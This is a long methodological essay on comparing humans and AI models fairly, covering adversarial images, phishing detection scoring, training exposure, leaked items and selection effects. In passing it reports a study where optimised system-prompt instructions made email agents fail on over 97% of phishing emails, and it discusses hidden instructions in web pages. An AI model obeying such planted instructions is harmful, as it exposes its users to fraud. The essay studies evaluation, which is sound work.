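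| Question, then picture without time limit | 81.0% | 79.4–82.5% | 6 |

Some of these counts depend on very small margins. One model scored 75.9%, just ahead of the people in the third row. But the difference between the first and last rows is much larger. Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, scored 74.9%, 8 points above the people who glimpsed the picture and 6 points below those who knew the question and took their time. A journalist could accurately report either that it beats people or that it loses to them.

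The 20 models included small and fairly old ones, so the counts don't show how today's best models compare with people. The strongest model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and was well ahead under every condition.

More time added 8.8 points even when people didn't know what to look for. Seeing the question first added 5.2 points for people with unlimited time but only 1.8 for those who got a glimpse, probably because knowing where to look helps little if you can't move your eyes in time. The gap between the worst and best conditions reached 24.4 points on RealWorldQA, one of the ten question sets. By comparison, the length of the mask made no measurable difference, and widening the pictures from 2.5 to 6.7 inches added 2.7 points.

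The order of question and picture has a rough counterpart in models, but viewing time does not. Six of the 20 models turn the picture into a list of numbers without access to the question, much like a person who hears the question only after seeing the picture and has to answer from memory. The other 14 process picture and question together. The six scored between 57% and 64%, lower than people did in every condition, though they also differ from the other models in size and training.

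Even the best human condition understated what people can do. On questions from V*, a set about small details in large photos, people with unlimited time and the question in advance got 60.6% right, where guessing would give 50%. The original V* paper reported 98.95% for people, on the full set and with the original answer options. Kang and colleagues suspect that the details were too small on their screens. On the laboratory monitor, a picture 6.7 inches wide is about 600 pixels across, so an object 20 pixels wide in a 2,000-pixel-wide photo shrinks to 6 pixels, and participants could not zoom in.

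This probably accounts for many of the cases in which models beat people. Kang and colleagues looked at the questions that the eleven strongest models of the second type got right and most people got wrong, even when people saw the question first and had unlimited time. V* and two other sets with real-world or high-resolution photos supplied 76% of these questions, but only 30% of all questions. Seeing the question first didn't help people on these questions, as one would expect if they couldn't make out the object at all. A test that let people zoom in would settle whether this was the reason.

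A test for a particular job should use that job's viewing conditions. A driver only glances at a road sign, but someone checking scanned invoices can enlarge them and look twice.

### What reaction times measure

Researchers sometimes compare how long people and models take, on the theory that harder images need more processing. But a reaction time runs from when the picture appears to when the answer is recorded, and much of that time can be unrelated to recognition.

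CIFAR-10H contains about 50 human judgments for each of 10,000 small photos. People judged each photo by clicking one of ten labels arranged around it, such as "deer" or "automobile". Butkus and colleagues examined 514,200 reaction times from this collection. Only 6.9% were under a second, and the largest group, 44.3%, were between 1 and 1.5 seconds. They think that finding the right label and moving the mouse to it plausibly added about a second.

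Including the time people spend selecting a label with the mouse distorts the ratios between response times. If people take 1.3 seconds over one picture and 1.5 over another, the second appears to need 15% more time. But if one second of each was spent selecting the label, the remaining times are 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, and the second picture needed 67% more. Comparing response times directly with a network's running time is even worse, because running time depends on the computer.

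Ranking the pictures by reaction time is safer, because a constant delay doesn't change the order and random variation in the delay only blurs it. Butkus and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.30 between people's reaction times and the time their recurrent network used. The correlation fell only to 0.26 when they allowed for how much people disagreed about each picture, so ambiguous pictures being slow for both doesn't fully explain it. A delay that differed between categories would be more serious, because if one label were harder to find, every picture in that category would seem harder to recognise.

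Experimenters can reduce the problem by giving people a simpler way to respond. Elsayed and colleagues had people keep two fingers on two buttons, so they didn't have to search for a label or move a mouse, though they still needed time to press.

### The counterpart for language models

Language models have no viewing time either, but experimenters can control how much they write before answering, what is in their context (the material supplied with the request) and which tools they can use. The length of a model's written reasoning is the nearest equivalent to a person's thinking time. In HumanVQA, the models that the researchers ran themselves could produce at most 8 tokens (words or parts of words), the GPT models 10 and the Gemini models 50. This left them little or no room to reason in writing, while people in two of the conditions could look for as long as they wanted. The amount of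 detail in the context also matters. When Kang and colleagues cut the number of tokens representing each picture from 1,280 to 16, the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 88% to 76%. Tools can make up for such limits, as a magnifying glass does for a person. Experimenters face the same choices when they test people and models on a suspicious email. A clerk who reads it on a phone may see only the sender's display name, while a model may receive the full address, have room for several pages of reasoning and be able to look up who registered the domain. If only the clerk is fooled, the hidden address and the lack of a lookup tool may fully explain the difference.

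## How answers are collected and scored

Even when a person and a model receive the same information, their scores depend on which answers they are allowed to give and how the experimenter counts them. An image classifier may label a patch of coloured noise "armadillo" because "noise" isn't on its list of labels, so a person who is free to say "noise" will look much harder to fool.

### Giving people the machine's labels

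In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested people on 48 patterns that another team had generated to make an image network, AlexNet, report familiar objects. AlexNet labelled one round golden blob "bagel", for example. People saw each pattern with AlexNet's label and one taken at random from the other 47 patterns, and had to guess which of the two AlexNet had given. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% for random guessing.

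People might have preferred "bagel" to "pinwheel" for the golden blob just because bagels are golden too, so another group chose between the network's first and second choices, which for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". Two more groups saw all 48 labels at once. One guessed the network's answer, and the other answered "What is this?" for themselves. A fifth group matched words such as "robin" to one of eight images that look like television static. In every version, more than 80% of people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

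Zhou and Firestone doubted that people would easily come up with "bagel" without some idea of the options. They suggested that people distinguish between resembling a thing and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier has to give the same answer in both cases, so part of the apparent difference between people and machines may come from the answer format.

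Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, re-analysed the data and found much weaker agreement. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of *people* who beat chance, which is a poor measure of how often each person agreed with the network. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, someone guessing at random would match the network once on average. Anyone who matched it at least twice therefore counted as agreeing, and so did half of those who matched it exactly once. About 26% of people guessing at random would match it at least twice and 37% exactly once, so 45% would count as agreeing with the network.

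| What people chose between | Chance | People above chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label and a random one | 50% | 98% | 74.2% |
| Network's first and second choices | 50% | 91% | 61.6% |
| All 48 labels, guessing the network's answer | 2.1% | 88% | 10.1% |
| All 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 90% | 10.0% |
| Eight static-like images | 12.5% | 81% | 29.0% |

Ten per cent is nearly five times the chance rate, so people's answers are related to the network's. But of the 335 people who saw all 48 labels, nobody matched the network on as many as half of the patterns. Agreement also varied widely between patterns. The one that the network labelled "chainlink fence" did look like one, but agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48.

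Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much the wrong labels affected agreement. They showed people ten of the patterns, each with the network's label and three others. For 100 people, the other three labels were random, and for another 100, the researchers picked labels that shared some visible feature with the pattern. For example, one pattern that the network labelled "volcano" contains a bright orange curve, so its other labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random and 28.5% of the time when they shared a feature with the pattern. Chance is 25%.

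The choice of images mattered as much. The original team had generated five patterns for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked people which of the five looked most and least like the named object. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, new participants agreed with the network well above chance on the "most like" patterns and below chance on the "least like" ones, although the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also generated their own static-like images, and people asked which of three matched a label did no better than chance.

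Neither set of labels gives a neutral measure. Random labels are often easy to rule out by colour alone, which raises agreement, and the researchers used their own judgement to choose tempting labels that would make guessing harder. A network trained on the usual set of photographs has 1,000 labels, too many for a person to search through. Together, the two studies suggest that people notice some of the features the network responds to but usually still find several labels plausible, whereas the network gives one label with over 99% confidence. Part of that contrast arises because the original team searched for patterns that would make a network confident, and neither study searched for patterns that would make people confident.

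### Comparing two altered images

People given time to look make few mistakes when they label photos with subtle adversarial changes. Veerabadran and colleagues found this even for changes of 16 brightness levels out of 255. The changes could still affect people in ways that labeling mistakes don't reveal.

They then asked people to compare images. In one experiment, people saw two copies of the same photo, for example of an omelette, one altered to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People could look for as long as they liked before choosing the copy that looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Over changes of 2 to 16 levels, their choices matched the networks' 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance (95% confidence interval). Even with changes of only 2 levels, they matched 52% of the time.

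A comparison can detect an effect that is far too small to change a label. Suppose the omelette looks 2% like a cat to someone, and the alteration raises this to 3%. The person will label both copies "omelette" every time. When the person is asked which copy looks more like a cat, everything the copies share cancels out, so only the extra 1% can influence the choice. People's impressions vary from moment to moment, so they will often pick the unaltered copy, but over thousands of trials they will pick the altered one slightly more than half the time.

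The researchers needed several versions of the experiment because each left open another explanation for the results. When people compared two cat photos, one altered to be more cat-like and the other less, the alterations might have sharpened one and blurred the other. When they compared an attacked photo with one that had the same perturbation flipped left to right, the two changes might not have been equally noticeable. Asking about both cats and trucks avoids these problems, because differences in sharpness or distortion can't explain why people's choices change with the question. But asking which omelette looks more like a cat is odd, and people may have understood the question in different ways.

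The researchers compared two kinds of attack, one using a network that analyses images through small local filters and the other using a network that can relate distant parts of an image directly. In separate tests, people chose the expected copy 51.5% and 52.5% of the time, which was too close to establish a difference. When people compared copies from the two attacks with each other, they chose the second kind 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance.

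Veerabadran and colleagues also gave the same two-way choice to a network that had not been used to make the images. At 2 levels, the network chose the expected copy 85.3% of the time and people chose it 52% of the time, so the changes again affected the network far more. People could choose the expected copy without mistaking an omelette for a cat, so the 52% does not mean that the attack fooled 52% of people, or even 2%.

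### Correcting for guesses

Someone who knows nothing will get half of a set of two-option questions right, but only a quarter of a set with four options. The usual correction is

corrected score = (p − g) / (1 − g),

where p is the share of right answers and g is the share that guessing would give. With two options, a score of 75% becomes (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. With four, a score of 62.5% becomes (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. Both scores lie halfway between chance and perfect.

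In HumanVQA, Kang and colleagues restored the original, usually longer lists of options for 192 of their two-option questions about pictures, and accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points in a new group of people. For people who knew the question in advance and had unlimited time, it fell from 73.6% to 57.8%. Most of this drop came from fewer lucky guesses. Guessing would have given 50% on the first version and about 25% on the second, and correcting for guessing gives scores of 47% and 44%.

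The same doesn't hold for every model. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, fell from 81.7% with two options to 51.3% with the original options, and its corrected score fell from 63% to 35%. It was 8 points ahead of those people with two options and more than 6 points behind them with the original options. Perhaps it could often reject one randomly chosen wrong answer but struggled when the most tempting one was included. Eight of the 20 models beat people with two options, and six did with the original options.

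People often have partial knowledge of the answer, but the correction assumes that they either know it or guess blindly among all the options. Dujmović and colleagues calculated an average agreement for the 48 noise patterns of 74.2% with two labels and 10.1% with 48. After correction these become 48% and 8%, although the patterns were the same. People could rule out many labels by colour or shape without knowing which of the rest was right, and this partial knowledge helps much more when there is only one wrong label to reject. Scores from tests with different numbers of options are therefore hard to compare even after correction, and it is safer to give people and models the same options.

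### A "cannot tell" button

People who have no idea what an image shows may prefer not to answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by changing a photo so much that people no longer recognise it, while the model still gives it the original, correct label. The study let five people sort such images into ten categories or press "cannot tell".

At the two largest changes, participants pressed "cannot tell" on 78% and 83% of trials, and their accuracy was 9% and 8%, slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing. The percentages imply that they answered only seven of these 35 trials and got three right, which suggests they sometimes saw something useful. If they had guessed at random on the other 28, they would have scored about 17% overall. The button therefore roughly halved their score, though neither figure is precise with so few trials.

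The model had no option to abstain and scored 100%, partly because Borji kept only images that it still labelled correctly. Letting it abstain when its confidence fell below some threshold would have made no difference, because its confidence stayed close to 100% even on images that had turned into coloured noise.

### Misses and false alarms

A person who checks messages for attacks can make two kinds of mistake: missing an attack or flagging a harmless message. Someone who flags everything never misses an attack but also flags every harmless message. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate *sensitivity*, how well someone tells the two kinds of message apart, from *bias*, how readily they flag things. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes bias as a threshold that people can move when the rewards and penalties change.

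The standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

Hits are the share of bad messages that someone flags, and false alarms are the share of good messages they flag. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If someone flags good and bad messages equally often, d′ is 0.

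Suppose a person flags 90% of bad messages and 30% of good ones, while an agent flags 70% and 5%:

- Person: d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.30) = 1.28 + 0.52 ≈ 1.81.
- Agent: d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.05) = 0.52 + 1.64 ≈ 2.17.

The agent misses three times as many attacks because it needs more evidence before it flags a message, but it is better at telling good messages from bad. If its developers lowered its threshold until it also flagged 30% of good messages, it would catch about 95% of the bad ones. This assumes, as is usual, that the evidence for good and bad messages follows two bell curves of equal width.

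A higher d′ is not enough to decide whether the person or the agent should do the job at their current thresholds for flagging messages. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are bad and each missed attack costs $10,000. The person misses one attack and raises 297 false alarms, while the agent misses three and raises about 50. If checking a false alarm costs $5, the person's mistakes cost about $11,500 and the agent's about $30,200. If checking costs $100, the person's mistakes cost $39,700 and the agent's about $35,000.

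Studies of phishing have used the same measure. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* reports that people in both experiments behaved cautiously but were still vulnerable because they were not good enough at recognising phishing. It also reports that people performed differently when judging a message than when deciding how to respond to it. An experimenter who asks people "Is this phishing?" but gives an agent a full inbox to deal with is therefore comparing two different tasks.

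Researchers also have to decide which answers count as hits. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* used a test in which people rated 40 emails on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". Both "possibly suspicious" and "definitely suspicious" counted as a hit if the email was phishing. Counting only "definitely suspicious" would lower both hits and false alarms. In theory d′ would stay about the same, but a report that gave only the hit rate would make the same people look more vulnerable.

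Perfect scores make d′ infinite, because z(0%) is minus infinity. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* handles false alarm rates of zero with a common correction, which adds half a false alarm to the count and one to the number of good messages. The result then depends on the length of the test. Suppose a person and an agent each catch 70% of bad messages and raise no false alarms, but the person sees 40 good messages and the agent sees 400. Even without correcting the hit rates, d′ is about 2.8 for the person and 3.5 for the agent. Researchers can avoid this difference by scoring both on the same number of messages.

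Many tests include no legitimate messages, so nobody can calculate d′ from their results. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that email agents could fail on more than 97% of phishing emails when given instructions optimised to make them fail. An evaluator would also need the agents' false alarm rate on legitimate email to tell whether the instructions made them worse at recognising phishing or just less willing to flag it.

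### Answers from language models

Language models often do better on grammar when judged by the probabilities they assign to sentences than by their answers to questions. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* also found that the probabilities and answers agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Researchers now have only limited access to these probabilities for many commercial models, so they can often study only the stated answers.

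Stated answers have their own biases. For example, some models prefer whichever option comes first. A model that always picks the first of two options scores 100% if the right answer always comes first, but 50% if it comes first half the time. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) therefore presents every pair of sentences in both orders. It reports accuracy and how often the model chooses the same sentence both times, which a model that always picks the first option never does.

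Models may also favour "yes". *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) confirmed this for basic logic problems by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The bias was slightly weaker for statements about what is possible, and the models leaned towards "no" for statements about what must be true. A strong enough "yes" bias can hide a model's knowledge. A model that always answers "yes" to "Is this sentence grammatical?" will be right only about the grammatical sentences, even if it gives them much higher probabilities than the ungrammatical ones.

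Dentella and colleagues and Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) disagree partly about how to collect answers. Dentella and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions, while Hu and Mahowald's paper, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, compared the probabilities of matching sentences. Comparing sentences removes the bias towards "yes", but it gives models an easier test if people still have to answer "yes" or "no". People could compare the same pairs instead.

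Experimenters also have to decide how to score responses without a verdict. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) counted "uncertain" as a separate answer. One of OpenAI's GPT models correctly identified about 94% of phishing websites. It labeled 2.9% of harmless websites as phishing and another 22.2% as uncertain. A browser using these labels would warn users about roughly 3% of harmless sites if it flagged only those labeled phishing, and about 25% if it also flagged the uncertain ones.

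Refusals raise the same difficulty. Kang and colleagues counted a model's refusals and other unusable outputs as wrong, but dropped trials in which a person pressed neither answer key. These rules made almost no difference to the results, because each affected less than 0.2% of responses. Such rules can matter a great deal in a test of attacks. Suppose an agent receives 50 malicious emails, flags 35, refuses to process 10 and obeys 5. Its accuracy at spotting attacks is 70% if refusals count as wrong and 87.5% if the researcher drops them. If refusals count as resisting, the agent resisted 90% of the attacks.

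## Differences in training and instruction

An adult who volunteers for a vision experiment has decades of visual experience, while a network in the same experiment may have been exposed only to its training images. If the person does better, the cause may be a better visual system or just more experience.

The table separates four kinds of exposure that can affect a result. Pretraining is general training on a large collection of images or text, and fine-tuning is further training on a particular task.

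| Exposure | In people | In models | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong experience | Decades of seeing, reading and talking | Pretraining | No exact match. Use a pretrained model and state what it learned from |
| Training on the task | Practice with feedback | Fine-tuning on labelled examples | The same examples and feedback for both |
| Exposure to the attack | Having met the trick, or a course on spotting it | Attacks of that kind in the training data | Both have met it, or neither has |
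| Instructions and practice just before the test | A briefing and some warm-up trials | A prompt, perhaps with examples | The same information and examples for both |

As with other test conditions, matching the training and instruction of people and agents matters less when the aim is to find out which is safer in a given job. In that case, staff should have taken their usual security course, and the agent should have had its developer's usual training.

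### The same-different dispute

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test consists of 23 problems made of simple outline drawings. Some are about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two, and others are about whether shapes are the same. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine small networks on every problem. The networks had two to six convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image. They learned many of the position problems but did worse on the same-different ones, and on some of those they barely beat guessing. In one of the hardest, one shape is a mirror image of the other. People in an earlier study needed about six examples to find that rule, but the best network was still close to chance after a million.

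The two kinds of problem used different drawings, which might have explained the result. The researchers made images that worked for both, each with two small black-and-white patterns. A network had to learn to tell either how the patterns were positioned (side by side or one above the other) or whether they were identical. It always learned the position rule quickly. On the same-different rule, more than half of the training runs never got beyond chance once the images were more than 60 pixels wide, even with 20 million training images. The researchers suspected that the network was learning a separate comparison for each arrangement of the patterns, and larger images allow far more arrangements. They suggested that brains avoid this problem through feedback, for instance in attention.

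Firestone took a longer paper by the same three researchers as evidence of a deep difference. People and networks chose between the same two answers, the drawings did not obviously favour people, and even ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. Firestone wrote that all the networks were at or near chance on same-different judgements, which is a stronger claim than the shorter paper makes. More importantly, these checks did not cover what each side had learned beforehand, and the contrast between six examples and a million counts only training on the task.

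Funke and colleagues then tried ResNet-50, which they also used for closed outlines. It has 50 layers and had already learned to classify over a million ordinary photographs. After training on 28,000 drawings per problem, it scored above 90% on all 23 problems. ResNet-50 has no feedback connections, so these problems can be solved without them. The earlier training on photographs had helped. When the researchers started the network from random settings instead, its accuracy fell more on the same-different problems than on nearly all the position problems. It would therefore be misleading to say that ResNet-50 needed only 28,000 images where the smaller networks had failed with a million.

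When trained on only 1,000 drawings per problem, ResNet-50 did worse on same-different problems than on position problems. Funke and colleagues reject the inference that people, who need only a handful of examples, judge sameness by some other mechanism. People have had a lifetime of practice at comparing things, while ResNet-50 had learned from photographs only to name objects. A human visual system that had to start from nothing might also find sameness harder to learn than position. Results from so few images also depend heavily on technical choices, such as the method for adjusting the network after each error.

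How fast a system learns is weak evidence of how it works once it has learned. A Spanish speaker usually picks up Italian faster than a Japanese speaker does, but that doesn't show that the two understand Italian through different brain mechanisms.

Ricci and colleagues cite an experiment in which newborn ducklings, with almost no visual experience, learned the concept of sameness from a single example. This weakens the argument from lifelong practice, because experience alone doesn't explain why animals learn the concept so fast. Evolution may have given the ducklings a head start that a network with random settings lacks, and if so, the comparison is still unequal.

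Puebla and Bowers (2021), in *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?*, raised a different objection. Funke and colleagues had tested ResNet-50 on new drawings generated by the same program as the training drawings. Puebla and Bowers made nine new sets that followed the same rule with different-looking shapes. After training on the original drawings, ResNet-50 did well on polygons, less well when the lines were two pixels wide instead of one, and poorly on coloured outlines and arrows. Training on more kinds of shape helped with most of the sets, but barely with arrows or pairs of lines when the training left those out. Puebla and Bowers concluded that the network had not learned the abstract relation.

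In Nautilus' *Same or Different?*, Puebla thought it "very unlikely" that convolutional networks would solve the same-different problem by themselves. Funke agreed that the networks were not generalising but warned against claiming that such networks in general cannot learn the concept.

Later work supports Funke's caution. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) used a transformer pretrained on captioned images. Transformers can directly relate distant parts of an image. After fine-tuning on 6,400 images of random squiggles, the network averaged 97.8% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. Without pretraining, it stayed at chance even on new squiggles. The choice of fine-tuning images also mattered, because the pretrained network scored only 50%, or chance, on squiggles after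 fine-tuning on photographs.

That network was much larger than those in the original study, and it was not convolutional. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to the small networks and changed only how they learned. Ordinary training looks for the weights φ (the network's adjustable numbers) that minimise the total error over all tasks,

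Σ Lₜ(φ),

where Lₜ is the error on task t, here one type of shape. Gupta and colleagues instead used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights θ that minimise

Σ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)).

The expression in brackets gives the network's weights after a small adjustment based on a few examples of task t, where α sets the size of the adjustment. The method therefore rewards the network for learning each type of shape quickly, rather than for performing well on all of them before the adjustment.

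The six-layer network was close to guessing on most types of shape after ordinary training but almost perfect after meta-learning, although both methods used exactly the same images. When the researchers left each type out of the training in turn and tested the meta-learning network on it, it scored about 95% or more on seven of the ten types and beat chance on the other three. In meta-learning, the network first practises on four to ten labelled examples of the shapes in question. This is close to the practice people got in the original experiments, but Puebla and Bowers gave their networks none.

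The 2018 failure therefore came from how the networks had learned, not from a fixed limit of small feedforward networks. The networks still needed tens of thousands of labelled drawings before they could learn from a handful, and there is no obvious way to compare that training with what a person experiences in childhood.

Current models still do much worse than people on some visual tasks. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested 25 models on intuitive visual reasoning. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, against 93.1% for people. But the same-different dispute is a reason not to assume from this gap that such models could never learn to do better.

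### Distorted images

Research on distorted photographs shows the importance of exposure to a particular kind of distortion. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) had people and three networks sort photographs into 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair", under twelve kinds of distortion. The networks had been trained on ordinary photographs. People did better on most of the distortions, many by a wide margin, and under strong noise one network labelled almost every image a bottle.

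The researchers then trained new networks on distorted photographs. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which changes each pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Even networks that had mastered eight kinds of distortion scored only 11% to 14% on a type of noise that was not in their training, where guessing would give about 6%. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

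A researcher could therefore report that the same kind of network is better than people at seeing through noise or far worse, depending on its training. It is harder to establish what people have been exposed to. They have all seen objects through rain or snow, but Geirhos and colleagues were confident that they had never seen many of the exact distortions in the test. People can still recognise things through a distortion that is new to them, such as a shower of confetti at their first carnival.

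In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets but still made different mistakes. People saw each image for only a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time. The biggest improvement came from training models on between 14 million and 940 million images, compared with about a million for the standard networks.

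A larger collection of training images may help a network to generalise, or it may just contain more distorted images. The researchers thought that CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images, had probably seen plenty of greyscale and low-contrast pictures but few of the stranger distortions. They also found that three networks trained with a newer method did unusually well on noise and low contrast. Their training had included recoloured and blurred copies of images. Ordinary networks trained on the same kinds of altered copies did just as well, so the advantage came from the copies rather than the newer method.

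Training a network against one attack can also make it more vulnerable to other changes in an image. The 2021 study included five networks trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. The stronger this training was, the worse the networks performed under random degradation. Rotating the image by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy. A comparison using only the attack they were trained on would not have revealed these weaknesses.

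*LAION-C* (2025) points out that blurred and noisy images are already common in training sets collected from the web, so they are no longer a good test of how models handle the unfamiliar. It introduced six new distortions, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers on these too. On this evidence, people have lost their general advantage at recognising objects in distorted images. Models and people can still make different errors when their accuracy is similar, as Athreya and Malladi found with silhouettes in 2026.

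Researchers still use old comparisons, however. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reanalyses the 2018 human data and includes the original three networks, whose designs date from 2014 to 2016. Such data can still help explain how errors arise, but they can't show how people compare with current models.

### Instructions and examples

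Even a short briefing can change the result of a comparison. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study by Lakretz and colleagues on nested sentences. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty," the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although "cabinets" is closer. People did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind, but the people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no examples or explanation of the task.

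Lampinen repeated the test with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, and put a few examples in the prompt. The model then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than the ones used to test people. *Language Models as Models of Language* adds that Lampinen re-examined the human results. Even after their training, people seemed to be near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, so they needed practice too.

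The examples given to the model and the training given to people could both have taught the answer pattern instead of just making the task clear. Anyone who discounts the model's result for this reason would have to discount the human result too. Lampinen's experiment undermines the claim that people have an advantage here.

Testing both sides with and without help avoids this problem. Suppose the results are:

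| | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 80% |
| Model | 52% | 84% |

People appear to be 28 points ahead if only they are trained, and the model appears to be 26 points ahead if only it gets examples. With equal help, people lead by 6 points when neither side gets examples, and the model leads by 4 when both do. The fair conclusion is that the two are close and that the model gains more from examples.

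Differences in practice between people and machines are easy to overlook. In the closed-outline experiment by Funke and colleagues, people did 48 practice trials, with feedback after each one, when they first saw each line colour. The network had trained on 14,000 images with black lines but had no practice with white ones. People would probably have coped with white lines without practice, but the experiment did not test that. Similarly, an experimenter who warns an agent that web pages may contain hidden instructions should also warn people that some of their emails may be forged, or warn neither.

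### Leaked test items

A test question has leaked if it appears in a model's training data. The model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. Suppose 30% of the questions in a test have leaked, and a model gets all of those right and 60% of the others. Its score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%. If people who have never seen the questions score 66%, the model scores 6 points higher overall despite doing 6 points worse than they do on questions it hasn't seen.

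If a share c of the test questions leaked into the model's training data and the model recalled every leaked answer, its score on the unseen questions is (s − c) / (1 − c), where s is its total score. Researchers often don't know c, especially when a company keeps its training data private, so it is safer to write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the model's score falls.

Test items can be new to a model and still be too similar to its training data. All the drawings in Funke and colleagues' same-different test were new to ResNet-50, but they looked like the drawings it was trained on. How different the items need to be depends on the claim being tested. New noisy photographs are enough to test whether a model can recognise objects in noise. To test how it handles unfamiliar distortions, researchers need distortions that its training data did not include.

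People may also have seen the test before. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Someone who remembers the puzzle from an earlier study can answer correctly without thinking. In a phishing test, an employee may recognise last year's fake parcel notice or hear about this year's from a colleague who has just clicked on it. Experimenters can ask participants afterwards whether they recognised an item, and report the results with and without those who did.

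Criminals reuse tricks that work, so an employee or a model that has seen the common ones is safer. But familiarity can still make a security test's result misleading if the test repeats messages that the employee or model has already seen, while real attackers would write new ones.

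## Test items chosen because one system fails on them

A security team that wants to compare an AI agent with its staff might give the agent the 200 phishing emails that fooled staff last year. The staff's score on these emails has to be zero, because the team picked only emails that staff had missed. If the agent catches 160, it will seem far better than the staff because of how the emails were chosen.

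### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose systems A and B each fail on 200 of 1,000 items, so both score 80%. If their failures are unrelated, they will both fail on about 40 items. If an experimenter keeps only the 200 items that A failed, A scores 0% on the resulting test and B scores about 80%. Keeping only the items that B failed reverses the scores.

If A and B share 100 of their failures, B gets half of A's failures wrong and scores 50%. If they share all 200, B also scores 0%. In general, B's failure rate on the items that A failed is

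P(both fail) / P(A fails).

B's score on the items A fails therefore depends both on how often B fails overall and on how much its mistakes overlap with A's. Even if B is worse than A overall, it can easily score higher on these items. The table shows an example in which B fails on 300 of the 1,000 items, again independently of A.

| Items in the test | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 70% |
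| A's 200 failures | 0% | 70% |
| B's 300 failures | 80% | 0% |

An attack tuned to one target is an extreme case of this, because the attacker keeps changing the item until that target fails.

These figures assume that A would fail on the same items every time. But people have lapses, and a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose A always fails on 100 of the items and has a one in nine chance of slipping on each of the other 900. It will fail on about 200 items in any one run, and half of those failures will be slips. If A is tested again on those 200 items without having learned anything, it will get about 89 right, and its score will rise from 0% to 44%.

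Because of regression to the mean, a company that sends everyone who clicked on a test email to a security course will probably see that group click less next time, even if the course is useless.

The same effect inflates the scores of systems chosen because they did well. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores were consistently biased upward when developers chose a model's best-scoring setup and then reported its score on the data they had used to choose it.

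### The image-crop dispute

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces of a photo from which people could still recognise the object. The Weizmann Institute's *Minimal Recognizable Configurations (MIRCs) Project* describes the method. The researchers began with ten greyscale photos and made five reduced versions of each piece by cropping it or lowering its resolution. If at least half of the viewers recognised a piece, other viewers saw its reduced versions. A piece was "minimal" if people recognised it but none of its five reduced versions. About 14,000 people took part, and each saw only one piece of each photo, so nobody could use a larger piece to work out a smaller one.

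Removing a little more from a minimal piece often made it unrecognisable. On average, the recognition rate fell by 71 percentage points for people but only 14 for the computer vision models tested on the same pieces. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

However, the researchers had selected the pieces using people's responses. At least half of the viewers had to recognise each minimal piece and fewer than half its reduced versions, so people's recognition rate had to fall. Funke and colleagues add that the average covered only minimal pieces that more than 65% of people recognised and reduced versions that fewer than 20% did, which guaranteed a drop of at least 0.45 for people. The selection did not guarantee a drop for the models, which may have had tipping points in other parts of the photos.

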